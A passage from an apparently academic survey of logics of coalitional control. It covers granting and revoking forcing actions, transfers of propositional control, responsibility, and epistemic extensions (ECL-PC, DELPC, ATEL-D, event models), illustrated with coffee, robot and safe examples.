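A third approach changes the game so that one agent can override the others. Galimullin and Ågotnes introduced it in *Dynamic Coalition Logic* in 2021 and developed it in an extended version, *Dictatorial Dynamic Coalition Logic*. They start from Coalition Logic on concurrent game structures.

A *forcing action* leads to the same next state whatever the other agents do. The grant (φ, i, ψ)⁺ gives agent i new forcing actions, so from each state where φ is true, i can move the system to any state where ψ is true. ATL-D, by contrast, cannot add actions.

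In the running example of both papers, a host and a guest start without coffee. The host can do nothing, pour coffee for herself or pour it for both. The guest can only wait. Once the host has coffee, nothing changes any more. The grant (guest has no coffee, guest, guest has coffee)⁺ adds the last column:

| Host's action | Guest waits | Guest takes coffee (new) |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | nobody has coffee | both have coffee |
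| pours for herself | only the host has coffee | both have coffee |
| pours for both | both have coffee | both have coffee |

This changes what each can guarantee for the next state:

| Goal | Host before | Host after | Guest before | Guest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the guest has coffee | yes | yes | no | yes |
| the guest has no coffee | yes | no | no | no |
| only the host has coffee | yes | no | no | no |

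The guest also gains a new action in the state where only the host has coffee. Previously neither agent could leave that state, but now the guest alone decides whether they stay in it.

A short rule gives the effect of any such grant on an objective goal, in a state where φ is true:

- A coalition containing i can guarantee the goal if it could before, or if the goal is true in *some* ψ-state.
- A coalition without i can guarantee the goal if it could before and the goal is true in *every* ψ-state.

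The old joint actions still lead to the same states, and the new actions lead to each of the ψ-states. A coalition that includes i can use a new action to reach the ψ-state it prefers, so any other coalition keeps a guarantee only if it holds in every ψ-state. In the example, the only ψ-state is the one where both have coffee, so the host keeps exactly the guarantees that hold there.

If i receives the power to move from any state to any other, agents outside i's coalition keep all their actions but can guarantee only what is true in every state. The host can still do nothing, pour one cup or pour two, and the guest cannot make her pour. The new power makes her choice irrelevant to the outcome but does not determine what she chooses. Likewise, an officer who can open the gate whatever the soldier does has not made the soldier open it. The updated game is still a concurrent game structure,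 so independence holds and the nested STIT statement still cannot be made true.

### Rival dictators and revocation

Galimullin and Ågotnes call a grant *executable* only if it never gives forcing actions to different agents in the same state, since two agents cannot both dictate the outcome. If a grant is not executable, [grant]ψ is vacuously true, as with a transfer program that cannot run, so one should use ⟨grant⟩ψ instead.

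When the same powers are granted one after the other, the later grant prevails. Suppose the guest first receives the power to take coffee, and the host then receives the power to move from any state where she has no coffee to any state where she has some. In the starting state, the host can then force the state where only she has coffee, even if the guest tries to take a cup. If the host receives her power first, the guest's attempt always succeeds.

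Revocation works through a list of powers to *keep*. The update (φ, i, ψ)⁻ preserves agent i's forcing actions from φ-states to ψ-states, and every forcing action that no item on the list protects disappears. To undo the guest's new power in the example, one has to list:

- all the host's forcing actions
- the guest's forcing actions from states where he has coffee to states where he has coffee
- the guest's forcing actions from states where he has none to states where he has none

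This removes the two new actions and restores the original game. If one forgets the host, the revocation is not executable. In the state where both have coffee, her only action is to do nothing. This counts as forcing because nothing can change, and without it she would have no action.

The published example of revocation shows a quieter version of this mistake. The guest has gained the power to take the host's coffee away, and a new policy is meant to let her drink in peace. The list mentions only the guest, so the host loses "do nothing" in the state where nobody has coffee. Before the policy, that action guaranteed that she would go without. Afterwards she has to pour, and only the guest can prevent her from getting coffee. (The text still lists the lost action among her forcing actions.)

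Revocation also leaves some powers in place. An action that leads to one of two states, depending on what the other agents do, does not count as forcing, even if the goal is true in both. An agent can therefore lose all its forcing actions and still be able to guarantee the goal. Galimullin and Ågotnes mention a broader definition, under which an action could force a set of states, but do not develop it.

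### What the new operators can express

The logic of granting and the logic of revoking are each strictly more expressive than Coalition Logic, and neither can express everything the other can. As with ATL-D, the proof for granting uses a state that the agent cannot reach. Such a state does not affect the truth of any formula of Coalition Logic or ATL, but a grant can make it reachable.

Both logics are also incomparable with ATL, because ATL formulas can describe what happens after any number of steps. They are also incomparable with strategy logic, a richer language with explicit quantifiers over strategies. Both have P-complete model checking, as does Coalition Logic. Galimullin and Ågotnes leave open how to axiomatise the two logics, how to combine granting and revoking in one update, and how to give a forcing power to a coalition without giving it to any of its members.

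### Variables as choices

Grossi and colleagues prove that CL-PC can be translated into STIT with groups if contingent ability is read as meaning that the present choices of agents outside the coalition leave φ possible. A CL-PC formula with m variables is satisfiable exactly when its translation and the formulas expressing CL-PC's assumptions are jointly satisfiable in a STIT model where each agent has at most 2^m choices. The bound matters because satisfiability for unrestricted group STIT is undecidable with more than three agents.

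In the small case, the sixteen valuations play the part of the histories through one moment. An agent's choice cells correspond to the ways of setting its variables, and the transfer 1 ⇝_p 2 redraws them:

| | Agent 1's cells | Agent 2's cells | Agent 3's cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 4, for p and q | 2, for r | 2, for s |
| after | 2, for q | 4, for p and r | 2, for s |

Variables thus represent independent choices, and the nesting result holds here too. "Agent 1 sees to it that A" becomes □_2,3 A, since A must hold whatever agents 2 and 3 do. "Agent 2 sees to it that A" becomes □_1,3 A. Nesting them gives □_2,3 □_1,3 A, which the union axiom turns into □_1,2,3 A, meaning that A is true under every valuation. In CL-PC, one agent cannot control how another sets its variables. In DCL-PC, it can only acquire the variables, and the choice then belongs to the new controller instead of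 the other agent.

### Whether responsibility moves with control

The models of van der Hoek and colleagues contain no notion of responsibility, but the translation suggests one. In the small case, p is true and agent 1 controls it, so [1 dstit] p is true. As soon as agent 2 receives control of p, [2 dstit] p becomes true and [1 dstit] p becomes false. On this reading, responsibility moves with control even though agent 2 has done nothing, because leaving a variable alone counts as a choice. This suits someone who takes over a running machine and could switch it off, but not an agent who causes damage and then hands over the controls. The model would need to record who last set each variable in order to hold agent 1 responsible for the value it left behind.

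In Norman and Reed's logic, the secretary becomes responsible for the payment and the treasurer remains responsible too. They object that transferring variables does not account for responsibility, group tasks or tasks whose means are left open. But their logic has no operator for ability and leaves the connection between actions and effects to a separate planning component, so it cannot show in advance that the secretary has no access to the account. A modeller who needs to know both who is able and who is responsible can calculate abilities first and then assign tasks.

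Dictatorial powers can leave responsibility divided. Ciardelli proposes that an agent *determines* the answer to a question if the answer is open beforehand but each of the agent's actions settles it. If Alice shapes a clay animal and Bob paints it without looking, Alice determines the shape and Bob the colour, so a child who asked for a red cat and got a blue one should complain to Bob. Before the grant, the host determines whether the guest gets coffee. Afterwards neither of them does, because each can leave the matter to the other, she by doing nothing and he by waiting. If both do so, he gets no coffee, and either of them could have prevented that.

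Responsibility for what another agent does later is harder to assign. Norman and Reed describe a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and kills his family. They assume that the killing is possible if and only if the patient can be at home, and infer that the consultant is responsible for the killing being possible. Their substitution rule permits this inference only if the equivalence is a law of the model, not just true in this case. A stronger axiom would allow the consultant to be responsible for the killing itself, but they reject this as a general principle of law. Whether the consultant was negligent depends on whether he knew what the release made possible, and their logic has no operator for knowledge.

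## Representing what agents know about who holds control

What an agent knows affects both whether it was negligent and what it can do with its power. Someone who can turn the dial of a safe but does not know the combination will open it only by luck. *Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, expresses such limits with an operator K_i. The formula K_i φ, read "agent i knows that φ", is true when φ is true in every situation that i cannot distinguish from the actual one.

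### Knowing that some choice works and knowing which

The order of the operators for knowledge and ability matters:

- K_i ◇_i φ: agent i knows that some setting of its variables makes φ true.
- ◇_i K_i φ: agent i can set its variables so that it then knows that φ is true.

Suppose there are three agents and two variables. Agent 3 controls p, which is true, and agent 1 controls q, which is false. Agent 1 sees q but not p, while agent 2 sees both variables but controls neither. The goal is p ↔ q.

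Agent 1 considers two situations possible. If p is true, it should set q to true, and if p is false, it should leave q unchanged. It therefore knows that some setting works, but not which one. Agent 1 gives control of q to agent 2.

| | Some setting works | Knows that some setting works | Can reach the goal and know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1, before | yes | yes | no |
| agent 2, before | no | no | no |
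| agent 1, after | no | no | no |
| agent 2, after | yes | yes | yes |

The pair controls q before and after the handover, so its contingent, α- and β-abilities stay the same. A modeller who calculated only those abilities would miss that one member of the pair now knows what to do.

For ◇_2 K_2 (p ↔ q) to be true, agent 2 has to see both p and q. If it saw only p, it could set q to match p but could not tell afterwards what value q had. In *Knowledge and Control*, van der Hoek and colleagues do not require agents to see the variables they control, so a modeller who gives an agent control of a variable may also have to let the agent see it.

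If an agent can *guarantee* an objective goal, its choice achieves the goal whatever values other agents' variables have. It therefore does not need to see those variables, and it will know that the goal is true if it sees its own. Ignorance of other agents' values matters only for contingent and β-abilities. Agent 2 has no guarantee here, since agent 3 can still change p.

When several joint choices may work, the members of a coalition also have to pick the same one. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate this with a gang of robbers. If the robbers can talk beforehand, their combined information only needs to identify a plan. If they cannot, each must identify the same plan, know that the others have identified it, know that the others know this, and so on.

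Agent 1 could reach the goal without handing over q if agent 3 showed it p. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) describes agents that can set their own variables and also make variables visible to other agents they choose.

### Not knowing the values

*Knowledge and Control* presents two extensions of CL-PC, one for each kind of ignorance. The first, ECL-PC(PO), deals with *partial observability*. Its models add a set V_i of visible variables for each agent i, who cannot distinguish valuations that agree on V_i. Below, N is the set of all agents, and M_i φ abbreviates ¬K_i ¬φ, "agent i considers φ possible".

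| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K_i φ → φ | whatever an agent knows is true |
| K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | an agent knows what it knows |
| □_N φ → K_i φ | agents know whatever no setting of the variables could make false |
| M_i p ∧ M_i ¬p → □_N (M_i p ∧ M_i ¬p) | if i cannot see p, no setting of the variables lets it see p |

A further axiom states that an agent considers every combination of values possible for the variables it cannot see.

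Under the third axiom in the table, everyone knows the allocation, because setting variables never changes who controls what. For the same reason, everyone knows who sees which variable. In the example, agent 1 therefore knows that agent 2 sees p, so it has a reason to hand over q.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the axioms are complete by using a normal form again. Each formula is equivalent to a list of full descriptions, which specify every variable's value, its controller and who sees it. With three agents and two variables there are 4 × 9 × 64 = 2,304 descriptions. Model checking and satisfiability remain PSPACE-complete. (The printed step for negation combines the complements of the individual descriptions with "or", which permits everything as soon as the list has two entries. It should permit only descriptions that are not on the list.)

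Later work drops the assumption that everyone knows who sees what. In *A poor man’s epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation*, by Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, agents may or may not observe what others observe, and programs can change who observes what. *Epistemic Boolean Games Based on a Logic of Visibility and Control*, by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, uses this kind of observation to analyse Boolean games, with model checking in PSPACE.

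### Not knowing who has control

The second logic, ECL-PC(UO), deals with *uncertainty of ownership*. Every agent knows the value of every variable, but agent i knows the controllers of only those variables in a set Ω_i. Agent i considers every allocation of the remaining variables possible.

In van der Hoek and colleagues' example, agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both variables are true. Agent 1 has no information about who controls what, so it considers all four allocations possible. It can make ¬p ∧ q true by setting p to false, but it does not know that it can.

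The truth values of the two operator orders are now reversed. ◇_1 K_1 (¬p ∧ q) is true, because agent 1 would see the result if it set p to false, but K_1 ◇_1 (¬p ∧ q) is false. A modeller should therefore check both formulas when an agent may know neither the variables' values nor who owns them.

The axioms state that agents know all objective truths, know who controls the variables in their own Ω_i, and have no information about what the others know of ownership. This logic is also complete, and both problems are again PSPACE-complete. (The last printed axiom needs a condition. It attributes to agent i knowledge of *every* description of which controllers it knows, and these contradict one another. Only the true description should count.)

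Van der Hoek and colleagues sketch a model with both kinds of ignorance and apply it to voting. Each agent has a preference, which nobody controls, and a vote, which it controls. Agents see all the votes but only their own preferences. Each agent then knows that it can vote truthfully or lie, but it cannot infer another agent's preference from that agent's vote.

Neither logic has transfer programs. To analyse the handover of q, one has to build two models and compare them.

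### Public transfers

Herzig and Troquard add knowledge operators to DLPC, in which gaining and losing control are separate steps. In the resulting logic, DELPC, they can describe the handover in a single formula. A model contains several possible worlds, each with its own valuation and allocation, and records which worlds each agent cannot distinguish. Agents can therefore be uncertain about values and ownership at once.

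Every step is public, so it takes place in all worlds. After "j gains q", every agent knows that j controls q. One can move such a step past a knowledge operator:

⟨step⟩ K_i φ ↔ K_i ⟨step⟩ φ

In the example, this formula is true:

⟨1 ⇝_q 2⟩ ⟨2 sets q to true⟩ K_2 (p ↔ q)

If p were false, agent 2 would set q to false instead. Agent 1 knows in advance that one of these two plans will work and that agent 2 will know which.

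In DLPC, 1 ⇝_q 2, the transfer of q from agent 1 to agent 2, begins by testing whether agent 1 controls q. Anyone who sees the transfer also learns that agent 1 controlled q, but the test does not rule out the worlds they considered possible in which agent 1 did not. Suppose agent 1 controls q, but agent 3 considers it possible that agent 4 does. The test succeeds in the actual world, so the transfer goes ahead. In the world where agent 4 controls q, agent 1 loses nothing and agent 2 gains q, so agent 3 wrongly considers it possible that agents 2 and 4 now share q.

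Herzig and Troquard therefore replace the test with a *public announcement* that agent 1 controls q, which removes every world where it does not. Agent 3 then knows that agent 2 is the only controller. Setting a variable needs the same correction, because an agent that publicly sets q reveals that it controls q. (The printed definition of an announcement tests the formula at the actual world instead of at each world, so a true announcement would never remove anything.)

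An agent that sees an action does not always learn the reason for it. In DELPC, when agent 2 sets q to true, agent 1 sees the new value but does not learn that p is true. Agent 1 could infer this if it knew that agent 2's strategy was to give q the same value as p. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives a card example of such an inference. To know what her action will reveal, a player must also know whether the observer knows her strategy.

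Satisfiability in DELPC is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for two or more, as in ordinary epistemic logic. Agents need not know what they control, but the modeller can require it by giving each agent control of the same variables in all worlds it cannot tell apart.

### Grants that tell agents where they are

ATEL-D, which Galimullin and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds knowledge to their logic of granting and revoking actions. Agents always know which actions they have, so an agent must have the same actions in any two states it cannot distinguish. Its strategy must also be *uniform*, meaning it chooses the same action in both states.

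Without this requirement, ignorance does not limit ability. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber who does not know the code of a safe. The original epistemic version of ATL counts him as able to open it, because "type 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" is a function from states to actions. Uniformity rules this out, but if the code happens to be 23087, "type 23087" is uniform and would work. The robber knows that a strategy of this kind exists without knowing which it is. So a strategy must also succeed from every state that the agents cannot distinguish from the current one. (ATEL-D's printed definition of ability, carried over from ATL-D, checks only the current state, but the following example needs the stronger requirement.)

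An ATEL-D update has the form [φ : α → A, B]⁺ or [φ : α → A, B]⁻. It changes the actions of the agents in A as in ATL-D. All agents in A and B also learn whether φ is true, so they can then distinguish φ-states from other states.

Two robots carry an oxygen tank between the salon, the balcony and Bob's room. Robot 1 detects only the strong Wi-Fi in Bob's room, so it cannot distinguish the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 senses only temperature, so it cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room. They are in the salon, and both must go right to reach Bob in one step, but robot 2 has only the action "left".

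| "Right" granted to robot 2 | Robot 1 knows where it is | Robot 2 knows where it is | Can ensure arrival in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere, and both told | no | no | no |
| outside Bob's room, and only robot 2 told | no | yes | no |
| only in the salon, and both told | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, robot 1 still does not know whether to go right, as it should in the salon, or left, as it should on the balcony. The third grant solves this because its condition is true only in the salon. The following formula is true there for each robot r:

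K_r ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ X atBob ∧ K_r [¬atBob ∧ ¬warm : right → {2}, {1}]⁺ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ X atBob

Each robot knows that they cannot yet ensure arrival in one step but could after this update. Either robot could therefore ask an administrator to make the update.

An update can be informative even if it changes nobody's available actions. The agents in A learn whether φ is true even if they already had the action being granted, or if a revocation fails because it would leave them with no actions. Galimullin and colleagues also outline an alternative in which agents infer where they are from receiving a new action.

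Model checking is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can get immediate answers to NP problems. Evaluating an ability formula requires finding a uniform strategy, whose choice in one state restricts its choices in others, so the usual state-by-state method for ATL no longer works. Because a strategy is short and easy to check, finding one is an NP problem. A formula may contain many abilities, some nested inside others, so the algorithm solves a polynomial number of these problems and uses earlier answers in later ones. It works out each update before evaluating the formulas that depend on it. The problem is at least this hard because it is already Δ₂ᴾ-complete without updates.

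### Secret transfers

In the example with p and q, suppose that agent 3 wants them to differ. Agent 1 secretly gives control of q to agent 2. Agent 3 still thinks that agent 1 controls q, and agent 1 cannot see p, so could match it only by luck. If a modeller treats the transfer as public, then in the model agent 3 knows about agent 2's new power. The modeller might then conclude that agent 3 will take precautions, such as hiding p from agent 2, when agent 3 doesn't know that it needs to.

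One can represent the secret with an *event model*, as van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, define it. Such a model lists the events that might be happening, when each can happen, what it changes and which events each agent considers possible. Treating "agent i controls q" as a variable c(i, q), two events are enough:

- *handover*: possible if c(1, q) is true; makes c(1, q) false and c(2, q) true
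- *nothing*: always possible; changes nothing

Agents 1 and 2 know which event occurs. When the handover occurs, agent 3 considers only the event "nothing" possible. The updated model pairs each situation with each event that can happen in it. Agent 2 controls q in the actual pair, but agent 1 still controls q in every pair that agent 3 considers possible.

Agent 3 now has a false belief, so K_3 has to mean "agent 3 believes", and the law K_i φ → φ fails. Neither DELPC nor ATEL-D can represent this belief, since the law holds in both.

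If agent 3 is only suspicious, it considers both events possible. It no longer knows whether agent 1 or agent 2 controls q, but it has no false beliefs. ATEL-D can represent the same kind of doubt about a grant, because an agent that does not know whether the grant's condition was true may not know whether anyone gained the action.

| Logic | What an outsider can fail to notice |
|---|---|
| ECL-PC(PO) and ECL-PC(UO) | control never changes, so there is no transfer to notice |
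| DELPC | nothing, because every step is public |
| ATEL-D | whether the condition was true, and so whether the grant took effect |
| event models | that anything happened at all |

Secrecy about information also comes in degrees. In *Boolean Observation Games*, van Ditmarsch and Simon (2022) study players who reveal the values of variables to chosen others. Everyone else knows which variables a player has revealed and to whom, but not their values. Van Ditmarsch and Simon also mention a weaker version in which outsiders do not even know whether a player has revealed anything.

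Van Ditmarsch and Kooi show that any event is equivalent to a sequence of events that each change one variable. One can therefore split a secret handover into a secret loss and a secret gain, much like the separate steps of DLPC. Herzig and Troquard propose adding event models to their logic and expect no great difficulty. Their example is a conference with double-blind reviewing, where reviewers don't know which papers their colleagues control or what opinions those colleagues have already given.
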